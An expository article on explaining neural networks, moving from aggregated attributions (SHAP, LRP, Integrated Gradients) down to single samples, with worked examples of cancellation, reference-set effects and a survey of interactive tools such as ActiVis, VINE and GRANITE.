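# Drilling Down from Aggregated to Single-Sample Explanations of Neural Networks: Methods and Risks

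## How one prediction, and many predictions at once, are explained

Drilling down from aggregated to single-sample explanations is a way of studying a neural network with interactive plots. The analyst starts with an explanation averaged over many inputs, marks part of a plotted distribution, and looks at the explanation for the inputs inside the mark. These steps can be repeated until one input remains. The technique belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, which aims to explain the outputs of models too complicated to read directly. The technique needs one calculation to explain a single output and another to summarise thousands of such explanations. Much of the trouble with it comes from the summary, because an average can hide what the analyst is looking for.

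### Explaining one prediction

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, its weights, which a training program tunes on examples. It takes in a list of numbers, the features, and returns an output, for instance a score for how strongly a photograph resembles a horse. One complete input is a sample: an image, a sentence, a row of a table. Between input and output lie layers of small units. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give the usual form of such a unit:

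$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\; w_{0k} + \sum_j a_j w_{jk}\Big)$$

The unit multiplies each number $a_j$ from the layer below by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. Its activation for that sample, $a_k$, is this sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. For example, if a unit has weights 0.5 and −1 and no constant, incoming values of 2 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.4, an activation of 0.6. Incoming values of 2 and 3 give 1 − 3, which is negative, so the activation is 0. Some units are active for only a few samples and others for many.

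Whereas activations describe the inside of the network, an attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. Samek and colleagues use a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. For one sample that the network rated weak, the low cement content and young age had negative attributions, while the large amount of blast furnace slag had a positive one that partly offset them. These attributions describe the model and may not hold for real concrete. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that most attributions are associations relative to some point of comparison, and become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

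Gradient methods start from slopes. The gradient lists, for each feature, how fast the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly, and the simplest methods report this slope or multiply it by the feature's value. Slopes can mislead. A feature may matter a great deal and still have a slope near zero, because the output has levelled off. Slopes are also noisy in deep networks: when Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, the gradient of the "barbell" score jumped about much faster than the score itself. Integrated Gradients, a widely used remedy, picks a reference input $x'$, moves in a straight line from there to the sample $x$, averages the slope along the way and multiplies by the distance covered:

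$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

The attributions then add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sarpong and Commey call completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) first runs the network forwards and stores every activation. It then treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, to the units that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to the sum in a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. Apart from what the constants absorb, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the attributions of the input features add up to the output. Variants of the rule favour positive contributions, which makes the result more stable. Under some rules, though, a feature that has no effect on the function's output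 can still receive relevance.

LRP's main practical advantage is speed. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues measured 204 explanations per second with LRP, 5.8 with Integrated Gradients and 2.4 with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the drop in the score. At those rates, averaging explanations over 10,000 images takes under a minute with LRP, about half an hour with Integrated Gradients and more than an hour with occlusion.

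Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the players. Imagine revealing them to the network one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the expected output moves as each arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average movement over all possible orders. With $d$ features, and with $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, the formula is

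$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

A network cannot run with inputs missing, so the unknown features are usually filled in with values from a reference set of other samples, and the resulting outputs are averaged. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and each player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each. Because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, and programs approximate instead. SHAP is the best-known family of methods built on this idea, and KernelSHAP is its most popular approximation.

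These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features. No method is a safe default either. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine methods on artificial data where they could measure the true importance of each component by altering it and observing the output. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, the best method reached 0.38 on silhouette images and 0.52 on time series. KernelSHAP scored 0.007 on time series. The plain gradient scored 0.98 on tables, but the benchmark defined true importance there as the change in output when a feature drops by a hundredth of its range, which is very nearly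 the definition of a gradient, so the score is less impressive than it looks. Averaging attributions over more samples does not correct the errors of the chosen method.

### Summarising many predictions

An attribution for one photograph can be shown as a heatmap over the photograph. VGG-16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so one attribution per pixel for 10,000 photographs comes to about half a billion numbers, too many for anyone to read. Visual analytics deals with this sort of problem. *VILOD* (2025), a paper about a tool for labelling images, quotes the standard definition, "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". In practice, the computer calculates and draws, a person looks and selects, and the computer calculates again. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends visual analytics when fully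 automatic methods fall short or do not suit the task.

What the computer draws first is usually an aggregated explanation, a summary of the attributions or activations of many samples. Write $R_{i,n}$ for the attribution of feature $i$ in sample $n$, with $N$ samples in all. The two common summaries are the signed mean and the mean absolute value:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{i,n} \qquad\qquad b_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |R_{i,n}|$$

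The signed mean of a feature's attributions measures the direction and size of its average effect on the output. The mean absolute value measures how far the feature typically pushes the output in either direction. The two can rank features in opposite orders. If one feature has attributions of +3, −3, +3 and −3 over four samples and another has +1 every time, the signed means are 0 and 1, and the mean absolute values are 3 and 1. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both to choose which parts of a dataset to keep. It uses the magnitude of the signed mean to play down features whose role changes from sample to sample, and the mean absolute value to find the most active features regardless of sign.

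The absolute value of the signed mean never exceeds the mean absolute value, and the two are equal only when no two samples have attributions of opposite sign. Comparing them is therefore a simple test for cancellation, but it works only if no attributions have cancelled earlier. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) deals with data in which each feature has a value at every time step, so its procedure sums a feature's attributions over time within each sample before averaging over samples. The user chooses whether that sum keeps the signs. If it does, a feature that contributed +2 at one time step and −2 at another enters the average as 0, and taking absolute values afterwards does not recover those contributions.

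Averaging activations loses information even when none of them are negative. A unit with an activation of 10 for one sample in a hundred and 0 for the rest has the same mean, 0.1, as a unit with an activation of 0.1 for every sample.

Scientists who use SHAP mostly report the mean absolute value for each feature, and often discard the features that score low. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is unsound. In its counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane and the output varies with the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point of the ring, and so is its mean absolute value. This happens because SHAP combines one coordinate of one data point with the other coordinate of another, which gives points off the ring, where no data exist. The function's values there were chosen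 so that everything cancels within each SHAP value. The paper's remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately, compute the SHAP values on the shuffled table and average those, because a small average then does justify dropping the feature.

Samek and colleagues describe a coarser summary, relevance pooling, which adds up attributions over a group of features $\mathcal{I}$ and a group of samples $\mathcal{G}$:

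$$R_{\mathcal{I},\mathcal{G}} = \sum_{n\in\mathcal{G}}\;\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}} R_{i,n}$$

The pooled figure measures how much of the total output for the samples in $\mathcal{G}$ came from the features in $\mathcal{I}$. With a method that conserves the output, such as LRP, the pooled figures for all the groups add up, at least approximately, to the network's total output over the dataset. Absolute values do not have this property, which is a good reason to keep the signs when the aim is to account for an output and not only to rank features. When $\mathcal{I}$ contains a single feature, dividing the pooled figure by the number of samples in $\mathcal{G}$ gives the signed mean for that group.

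Samek and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the concrete samples into three groups of similar mixtures, and they divided the features into age and ingredients. Most of the pooled contributions were negative, especially those of age, but in one cluster the ingredients contributed positively to the predicted strength. A single average over the whole dataset would have hidden this difference between clusters.

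### When opposite effects cancel

The smallest model that shows complete cancellation has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs their product, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$. Each input is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability, so the output is 1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. The reference set contains all four combinations of inputs.

To find the Shapley values for a sample $(x_1, x_2)$, start with the expected output for each set of known inputs:

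- With neither input known, the expected output is the average over the reference set: $v(\varnothing) = (1 - 1 - 1 + 1)/4 = 0$.
- With only $x_1$ known, the value of the other input comes from the reference set, where it is +1 twice and −1 twice. The average of $x_1 \cdot (+1)$ and $x_1 \cdot (-1)$ is 0, so $v(\{1\}) = 0$.
- With only $x_2$ known, the same reasoning gives $v(\{2\}) = 0$.
- With both known, the output is the real one: $v(\{1,2\}) = x_1x_2$.

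Two inputs can arrive in two orders. If $x_1$ comes first, it moves the expected output from 0 to 0 and contributes nothing, and $x_2$ then moves it from 0 to $x_1x_2$. If $x_2$ comes first, $x_1$ contributes the whole $x_1x_2$. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_1x_2$$

which is +1/2 when the output is 1 and −1/2 when it is −1.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
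|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | +1/2 | +1/2 |

Each column of attributions contains two values of 1/2 and two of -1/2. The signed mean is 0 for both inputs, and the mean absolute value is 1/2. Someone who saw only the signed means would conclude that the network ignores its inputs, even though they completely determine its output.

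The equal split follows from an older theorem, which says that the Shapley formula divides whatever a set of inputs contributes only jointly equally among its members. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020) give a short proof in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*. The result still depends on the reference set. Sarpong and Commey work through the same product at the sample (1, 1) using Integrated Gradients. With (0, 0) as the reference input, each feature gets 1/2. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the reference. Both answers are valid because they compare the sample with different references.

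Mase and colleagues encountered this cancellation in their own method, cohort Shapley, which uses no artificial mixtures of samples. To find what a feature contributes for one person, the method gathers everyone in the data who resembles that person on the features known so far (the cohort). It then records how much the cohort's average prediction changes when members must also resemble the person on one more feature. For the product model, this gives the same +1/2 and −1/2 as before. Mase and colleagues point out that such values average to zero over a whole dataset, so the average is of no interest. They therefore use the square of the difference between the cohort's average and the overall average in the Shapley formula, instead of the difference itself.

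In the product model, the squared difference is 1 when both inputs are known and 0 otherwise, whether the output is 1 or −1. Each input therefore gets 1/2 in all four samples, and so 1/2 on average. (Squaring the attributions computed from the unsquared difference would instead give 1/4.) When averaged, the squared-difference attributions divide the variance of the predictions among the features. The variance here is 1, and each input accounts for half of it. But squaring removes the direction of the effect, so a sample with output 1 gets the same attributions as a sample with output −1.

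Positive and negative values can cancel almost as completely in real data. In *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) applied the unsquared method to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will offend again. They used records of 5,278 Black and White defendants from Broward County, Florida, and coded a prediction of reoffending as 1 and a prediction of not reoffending as 0. The value for race was positive for every Black defendant, with a mean of 0.067, and negative for every White defendant, with a mean of −0.101. These values cancel over all defendants, but their mean absolute value works out at about 0.08. They also nearly cancel within each gender, with a mean of 0.002 among men and −0.006 among women. Splitting the data reveals a hidden effect only if the split separates the positive values from the negative ones. Race was not an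 input to COMPAS, so these values measure how much learning a defendant's race changes the expected prediction. They do not show that the program used race, and Mase, Owen and Seiler draw no conclusion about its fairness.

### Why an analyst looks below the average

The mean absolute value prevents cancellation between samples, but it still shows very little about how a feature acts. For example, in a model whose output is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, each input has its own effect, unlike in the product model, and the Shapley values are $x_1/2$ and $x_2/2$. The signed means are again 0 and the mean absolute values again 1/2, as for the product. (The squared version gives 1/4 per input, but only because this output varies less; the two inputs still have equal shares.) From the signed and absolute means, an analyst therefore cannot tell whether each input works alone or has an effect only in combination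 with the other.

Averaging over only part of the data distinguishes the two models. Among the samples with $x_1 = +1$, the mean attribution of $x_1$ is +1/2 in the additive model. In the product model it is still 0, because the attribution is +1/2 for one sample and −1/2 for the other.

Interactions in real models are usually less extreme. Samek and colleagues describe a study of a mortality risk model built from decision trees and fitted to 14,407 people. SHAP values for age rose with age, but they differed noticeably among people of the same age, partly because the effect of age depended on sex. This interaction made the predicted risk slightly higher for women at young ages, much higher for men around sixty, and about equal in old age. An average over everyone shows that age matters but omits these details.

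An average can hide a fault in the model. Samek and colleagues also recount how the best-performing model in the PASCAL VOC competition, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, identified horses partly by a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of many horse pictures. The tag had gone unnoticed in the dataset for almost a decade. An average heatmap of all the horse pictures would show a moderately bright corner whether the model relied on that corner heavily in some pictures or slightly in every picture. To tell the two apart, someone has to look at a few of the pictures in which the corner has a high attribution. Researchers made such discoveries more or less by accident, by studying suspicious heatmaps one at a time, which is impractical with millions of images. This is why they want to start from the average and narrow down. It is not obvious what to compute for each narrower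 group, because, as *VARSHAP* (2025) points out, SHAP usually simulates a missing feature by drawing values from the whole dataset, so even the explanation of a single patient depends on all the others.

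## Selecting a subset and recomputing its explanation

The narrowing itself is easy to define. Let $S_0$ be the set of all samples. At step $k$, the analyst plots the distribution of some quantity $q_k$ over the samples that remain, marks the interval from $a_k$ to $b_k$, and keeps the samples inside it:

$$S_k = \{\,n \in S_{k-1} : a_k \le q_k(n) \le b_k\,\}$$

The tool then shows an explanation of $S_k$. The analyst plots another quantity, marks an interval of it, and repeats the process until one sample remains.

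With fixed limits, the order of the steps does not affect the final subset, because it always contains exactly the samples that meet every condition. With relative limits, the order can matter. Keeping the top 4% by one quantity and then the top 4% of those samples by another usually gives a different subset than applying the steps in reverse. The order can also matter if $q_k$ is an attribution that the tool recalculates after each selection.

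### From 10,000 samples to one

This example uses the copyright tag in the horse photographs, with invented numbers. An analyst has 10,000 photographs and every pixel's LRP attribution for the horse score. For each photograph, the analyst adds up the attributions in the bottom left corner. The average sum is 0.02, and the average heatmap shows nothing remarkable in that corner.

The analyst plots the horse scores and selects the high end, which leaves 400 photographs. In a histogram of their corner attributions, most values are near 0.1 and a small clump is above 2. Selecting the clump leaves 25 photographs. The analyst opens one and finds that the bright part of the heatmap lies over a copyright tag.

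| Set | Selected on | Samples | Mean attribution of the corner | Weight of one sample in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | nothing yet | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.01% |
| $S_1$ | horse score | 400 | 0.26 | 0.25% |
| $S_2$ | corner attribution | 25 | 2.6 | 4% |
| $S_3$ | a single click | 1 | 3.1 | 100% |

The 25 photographs are 0.25% of the data but account for about a third of the corner's total attribution (65 out of 200). The analyst has discovered the separate clump in the histogram and the tag in the picture. The jump from 0.26 to 2.6 is a result of the selection, since the analyst kept these photographs because their corner attributions were high.

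### What the analyst selects on

The quantity $q_k$ can be an input feature, an output, an activation or an attribution. Selecting on input features can pick out a group such as men over 60 with type 2 diabetes and hypertension, an example from *Optimizing Visual Analytics Workflows* (2026). Anyone can apply such a condition to new patients without running the network. Selecting on the output can pick out high scores or, if the correct answers are available, mistakes.

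Analysts can select samples that activate a particular internal unit, although they may not know what the unit represents. They can also select samples with similar attributions for a feature, but attribution methods often disagree, so the subset can depend on the method used.

The product model shows how much the choice matters. For inputs of −1 and +1, a network with two hidden units computes the product exactly:

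$$f = 2\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1) + 2\max(0,\;-x_1-x_2-1) - 1$$

The first unit is active only when both inputs are +1, and the second only when both are −1. With the attributions from the previous section (+1/2 for each input when the output is 1, and −1/2 when it is −1), four plausible selections give these results:

| Selected on | Condition | Samples kept | Mean attribution of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
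| Input feature | $x_1 = +1$ | (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) | 0 |
| Output | output is 1 | (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) | +1/2 |
| Activation | first unit is active | (+1, +1) | +1/2 |
| Attribution | attribution of $x_1$ is positive | (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) | +1/2 |

A tool can also treat the unselected samples in two ways. Filtering removes them from the plots and the calculations. In the dashboards that *Optimizing Visual Analytics Workflows* describes, for example, algorithms and statistics run only on the filtered subset. Highlighting colours the selected samples and keeps the others visible, so the analyst can still see how unusual the selection is. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) presents a tool that offers both, and uses "brushing" only for highlighting. Elsewhere the word often covers both, so a reader told that "the analyst brushed the high scores" can't tell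 whether the averages on screen still include the unselected samples.

### Three meanings of "recompute"

If a tool displays a "recomputed" explanation for the 400 photographs, the simplest possibility is that it re-averaged, taking the signed mean of the stored attributions over the selected samples only. Re-averaging takes almost no computation and changes no attributions. The mean for a set is therefore always the weighted mean of the means for the samples the analyst kept and those they dropped, and the last remaining sample has the same attributions as at the start. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) re-averages groups that an algorithm selected. It clusters simulated samples by their SHAP values, which separates two subgroups within one class, and then averages the values in each cluster to show how a typical member reached its prediction.

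The tool may instead have rerun the attribution method with the subset as the reference set, drawing values for missing features only from the selected samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that changing the reference set changes the quantity the method estimates, so the new numbers are not just better or worse estimates of the same quantity.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how attributions depend on the reference set, using a model that adds up its four inputs. For the sample (1, 2, 3, 4) and a reference of all zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With references drawn at random between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Every sign changes, although the model and the sample are the same. Both sets of attributions are correct, because the inputs are above zero but below the average of the random references. Plain gradients and LRP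 use no reference set, so rerunning them on a subset reproduces the stored attributions.

Refitting means fitting a new simplified model, clustering or projection to the subset. The simplified model, called a surrogate, is often linear and imitates the network over a limited range of inputs. LIME, a popular method, fits a surrogate around a single sample using random variations of it. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) note that LIME's results can differ from run to run and depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user sets. A projection places samples on a flat map according to their similarity. If the tool redraws the map for each subset, a sample can move without any change in its attributions.

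Knowing that an explanation was recalculated is not enough to tell which of these happened. In *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), clicking on a sample triggers a new LIME or SHAP calculation for it but does not necessarily change the reference set.

### The three operations disagree

In the product model, take the two samples with output 1, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Re-averaging gives 1/2 for each input, as in the table above. To recompute the Shapley values with these two samples as the reference set, start with the sample (+1, +1):

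- With neither input known, the expected output is the average over the reference set, (1 + 1)/2 = 1.
- With only $x_1$ known, $x_2$ is +1 in one reference and −1 in the other, so the expected output is (1 − 1)/2 = 0.
- With only $x_2$ known, the expected output is 0 in the same way.
- With both known, the output is 1.

Adding $x_1$ first changes the expected output from 1 to 0, and adding it second changes the output from 0 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average of −1 and +1, which is 0. The same holds for $x_2$, and for both inputs of the sample (−1, −1). Taking absolute values does not help, because every attribution is already 0.

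A linear surrogate fitted to these two samples also shows no effect. Both outputs are 1, so a constant fits perfectly. (So does any pair of opposite slopes, because selecting on the output has left only samples whose two inputs are equal.)

If the analyst selects $x_1 = +1$ instead, the output equals $x_2$. Re-averaging still divides the credit evenly, with a mean absolute value of 1/2 for each input. But recomputing against the subset gives 0 for $x_1$ and +1 or −1 for $x_2$, and a linear surrogate gives $x_2$ a slope of 1.

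| Selection | Re-averaging | Recomputing against the subset | Refitting a linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is 1 | Mean 1/2 for each input | 0 for each input | A constant fits |
| $x_1 = +1$ | Mean absolute value 1/2 for each input | Mean absolute value 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$ | Slope 1 for $x_2$ |

Re-averaging measures what each input contributed to the selected samples' outputs compared with the original reference set, while recomputing against the subset measures what distinguishes the selected samples from one another, which may be very little if they were selected by output. Shapley values add up to the sample's output minus the average output of the reference set. If the analyst keeps horse scores between 8 and 10, the recomputed attributions for any of those photographs must therefore add up to between −2 and 2, whatever made the scores high.

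There is a good case for recomputing the explanation when the subset is selected by input features. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) trains a small neural network on data in which the output rises by 3 per unit of $x_1$ when $x_3$ is positive and falls by 3 otherwise. The original Shapley values for $x_1$ have slopes of only 1.5 and −1.5 in these two regions, because the Shapley formula assigns half of the joint effect to $x_3$. Recomputing the values within each region gives slopes close to the true slopes of 3 and −3.

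The paper also uses Shapley values to choose further splits automatically, this time in data where the slope of $x_1$ depends on several other features in turn. With models made of many decision trees, the algorithm went beyond its first split in 87% of 30 runs when it recomputed the values after each split, and in 10% when it did not.

Stored Shapley values can give credit to features that the model does not use in a region. Amoukou and Brunel consider a model that uses only $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative, and only $x_3$ and $x_4$ when it is positive. A sample with negative $x_6$ generally gets non-zero values for $x_3$ and $x_4$, because the calculation replaces its $x_6$ with positive values from other samples. Averaging the stored values over the region does not remove this credit. Restricting the reference set to samples with negative $x_6$ does, because $x_6$ can then no longer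 be replaced with a positive value.

### When a sample is its own reference set

If a tool recomputes against the current subset all the way down, the last step of the drill-down always fails. The proof rests on a result that Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, and *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) both prove. The Shapley value of a sample $x$ against a reference set $S$ is the average of its values against each member $r$ separately:

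$$\phi_i(x; S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{r\in S}\phi_i(x; r)$$

To calculate $\phi_i(x;r)$, the program takes the known features from $x$ and the others from $r$. When one sample remains, $r$ is $x$ itself. For any set $A$ of known features, the program then fills the gaps in $x$ with the values that $x$ already had, so the input is always $x$ and $v(A) = f(x)$. Every difference in the Shapley formula is therefore

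$$v(A\cup\{i\}) - v(A) = f(x) - f(x) = 0$$

and every Shapley value is 0, for any model and any sample. Integrated Gradients has the same problem, because its factor $x_i - x'_i$ is 0 when the reference input is the sample. In the horse example, a tool that used SHAP in this way would show a blank heatmap for the last photograph, and the analyst might conclude that the tag had no effect.

The attributions shrink even before the drill-down reaches a single sample. When a subset of $n$ samples serves as its own reference set, each sample is one of its own $n$ references, and comparing it with itself contributes 0. This self-comparison makes up 4% of the average with 25 samples and half of it with two. The other references may also be so similar to the sample that little remains to explain.

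Merrick and Taly show this with a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They explain the model's low prediction for one highly educated person. When they compare this person with the 55% of references that are most similar to the person in their effect on the explanation, every attribution is between −0.01 and 0.02. Marital status alone has an attribution of −0.28 when the comparison is with another group, which makes up 10% of the references and has an average prediction of 0.67.

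The signed mean is also uninformative when a subset serves as its own reference set, because the exact Shapley values of each feature then average to 0 over the subset, whatever the model. Explaining $x$ against $r$ means changing features from their values in $r$ to those in $x$ one at a time, in every possible order. Explaining $r$ against $x$ makes the same changes backwards, so each attribution has the same size and the opposite sign. The subset contains every such pair in both directions, so the attributions cancel. This also applies to the full dataset, which is why the signed means were 0 for both the product model and the additive one. An analyst who recomputes against the subset has to look at absolute values or individual samples.

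Cohort Shapley, the method of Mase and colleagues, avoids the blank result because it always compares against the overall average. Even when the cohort has shrunk to the target person alone, the method still divides the difference between that person's prediction and the overall average among the features.

A tool should therefore show, beside each explanation, the operation that produced it. If the method uses a reference set, the analyst also needs to know which samples it contains, their number and average output, and whether the selection changes the set. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) likewise holds that interpreting Shapley values usefully requires access to the reference distribution. The tool should also keep the conditions used to select the subset visible. *Intelligent Drill-Down* (2026) shows them as a trail of links, and clicking a link returns the user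 to that level.

A sensible default is to keep the reference set fixed as the subset shrinks, and to let the analyst change it deliberately. Merrick and Taly argue that the person asking for an explanation should choose references that suit the question. In their example, a model gave a rejected loan application a default-risk score of 0.28. When the reference set was all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When it was only accepted applications, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The second comparison is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know. It uses a contrasting group as the reference set, which a tool that always takes its references from the current selection could not do.

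### Regions chosen by hand and by algorithm

In the methods described so far, a person draws every interval. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, accepts that this is useful but objects that the resulting subsets may not be the ones on which the model behaves differently. Samples that an analyst groups together may have little in common inside the model. One of his examples is ActiVis, where users select samples by hand and compare their activations.

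The product model supports the objection. The two samples with output 1 seem to form a uniform group, and re-averaging gives them the same attributions. But raising $x_1$ from −1 to +1 increases the output for the sample where $x_2$ is +1 and decreases it for the sample where $x_2$ is −1.

VINE looks for such differences automatically, one feature at a time. For each sample, it varies the chosen feature over its range, holds the others fixed, and records the predictions as a curve. It groups curves with similar slopes and then fits a decision tree with a single split, which gives each group a short description such as "$x_2 > 0$". It then merges groups whose descriptions use the same feature and direction and have thresholds within 5% of the feature's range. In the product model, the curves for $x_1$ fall into a rising group and a falling group, and the sign of $x_2$ separates them perfectly.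 In general, one split may describe a group poorly, so Britton checks how well the samples that satisfy each description match the group.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, object that clustering often produces regions that people cannot interpret. Their method splits the data by simple conditions from the start. It relies on the observation that explanation methods disagree for two reasons: they handle joint effects differently, and they handle dependence between features differently. Where neither is present, the methods agree. GRANITE therefore searches for regions in which two chosen explanations, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, are as close as possible. For a region $\Omega$ it measures

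$$\mathcal{R}(\Omega) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\Omega}\Big[\sum_i \ell\big(\phi_{1|\Omega}(i) - \phi_{2|\Omega}(i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is, for example, the square. The subscript means that the reference set for each explanation contains only samples from $\Omega$, so GRANITE always recomputes against the subset.

One useful pair is a feature's "pure" effect, the change in the expected output when that feature becomes known first, and its "full" effect, the change when it becomes known last. In the product model, each input has a pure effect of 0 and a full effect of $x_1x_2$, so the disagreement, measured by squared differences, is 1 per input, or 2 in total. After a split on $x_2$, the model is $x_1$ in one region and $-x_1$ in the other, so the pure and full effects are equal and the disagreement is 0.

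The algorithm grows a decision tree. For each feature, it tries up to 40 thresholds and recomputes both explanations on each side. It then makes the split that leaves the least disagreement. It repeats this within each part until it reaches a set depth or a further split would leave fewer than 20 samples on one side. Then it undoes splits that achieved too little.

Recomputing so often would be slow, so GRANITE first runs the model on combinations of every pair of samples and stores the outputs. It can then explain any region by averaging the relevant outputs. Storage grows with the square of the number of samples, from a million outputs per feature for 1,000 samples to a hundred million for 10,000.

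On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, Herbinger and colleagues learned the regions on one part of the data and measured the disagreement between pure and full effects on another. For a neural network, 26% of the original disagreement remained after one level of splitting, 10% after two and 3% after three. In a similar analysis with a tree-based model, the splits on working day and hour separated the rush-hour peaks of working days from the afternoon peak of other days. An analyst familiar with commuting would probably have tried the same split by hand, so the algorithm is more useful where no one can guess how to split the data.

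Agreement between explanations does not guarantee that a region is real or relevant, although it is a reasonable goal. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* introduced GADGET, an earlier method that GRANITE includes as a special case, and tested it on data in which only $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a joint effect. When GADGET could split on any feature, it also split on $x_3$, which was merely correlated with $x_2$, and sometimes on $x_4$, which had no effect. A preliminary test for joint effects prevented this. GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, because a gradual change may require many regions.

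Such an algorithm also cannot replace selection by the analyst. A doctor who wants to know why the model fails on a certain group of patients has to select those patients, even if the model treats them like everyone else. The GRANITE paper applies its method only to tables, where a condition such as "working day" has an obvious meaning. In the horse photographs, the equivalent would be a condition on the brightness of a single pixel, which cannot isolate a copyright tag. The analyst found the tag by selecting photographs based on the attribution of a whole corner and then looking at them.

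## What existing tools let an analyst select and recompute

To repeat the horse example on real data, an analyst needs a tool that recomputes the explanation for a marked range of samples, allows further selections within that range, and finally shows the explanation for a single sample. Of the seven tools compared below, only a 2017 system for hospital data does all three, and it works only with yes-or-no features. In most of the others, analysts cannot mark a range, so they pick classes, clusters or points on a map.

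### The first tools, 2017 to 2021

To understand a network, some engineers at Facebook followed individual examples they knew well, and others compared groups, such as articles on different topics. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) combined the two approaches in one grid, with a column for each unit in a chosen layer and a row for each subset or single sample. Darker dots show stronger activations, which for a subset are averages over its members. The analyst defines a subset by a condition on the input, the correct label or the output, such as age > 20, and can place a single sample in the row below it.

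One matrix multiplication gives all the averages. Let $A$ have a row for each sample and a column for each unit, and let $M$ have a row for each sample and a column for each subset, with a 1 wherever the sample belongs to the subset. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of subset sizes, the averages are

$$\bar{A} = D^{-1}M^{\top}A$$

Re-averaging activations over a subset of samples gives a row containing each unit's mean activation. For example, two samples with activations (2, 0) and (4, 6) in two units give the row (3, 3). According to Kahng and colleagues, this computation takes about as long as testing the model, and they used it on a dataset of 5 million samples.

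ActiVis is less suited to narrowing down a selection. Defining a new subset takes time because the tool has to load the dataset into memory to check which samples qualify, and the paper describes no way to select within a selection. The tool also has no histogram to mark. The developers did try showing the variance and distribution of each unit's activations when one researcher wanted more than averages. Others warned that such summaries could mislead because they miss patterns that involve many units at once, and the developers added a two-dimensional map of the samples instead.

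The paper's main example shows why nested selection matters. An imaginary user has a network that sorts questions into six types. It often mistakes questions about numbers for requests for a description, especially if they begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She selects all the questions that begin this way, sees no pattern in their average activations, and infers that the network may not have learned to tell their purposes apart. But the selection includes several types of question, and averaging clear but different patterns can also hide them. She would have to split the selection by type to find out which explanation is right.

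Three Facebook engineers and data scientists tried ActiVis on their own models for an hour each. One noticed units that never activated and decided to change the training settings. The sessions suggest that practitioners can use the tool, but nobody checked whether the participants' conclusions were right.

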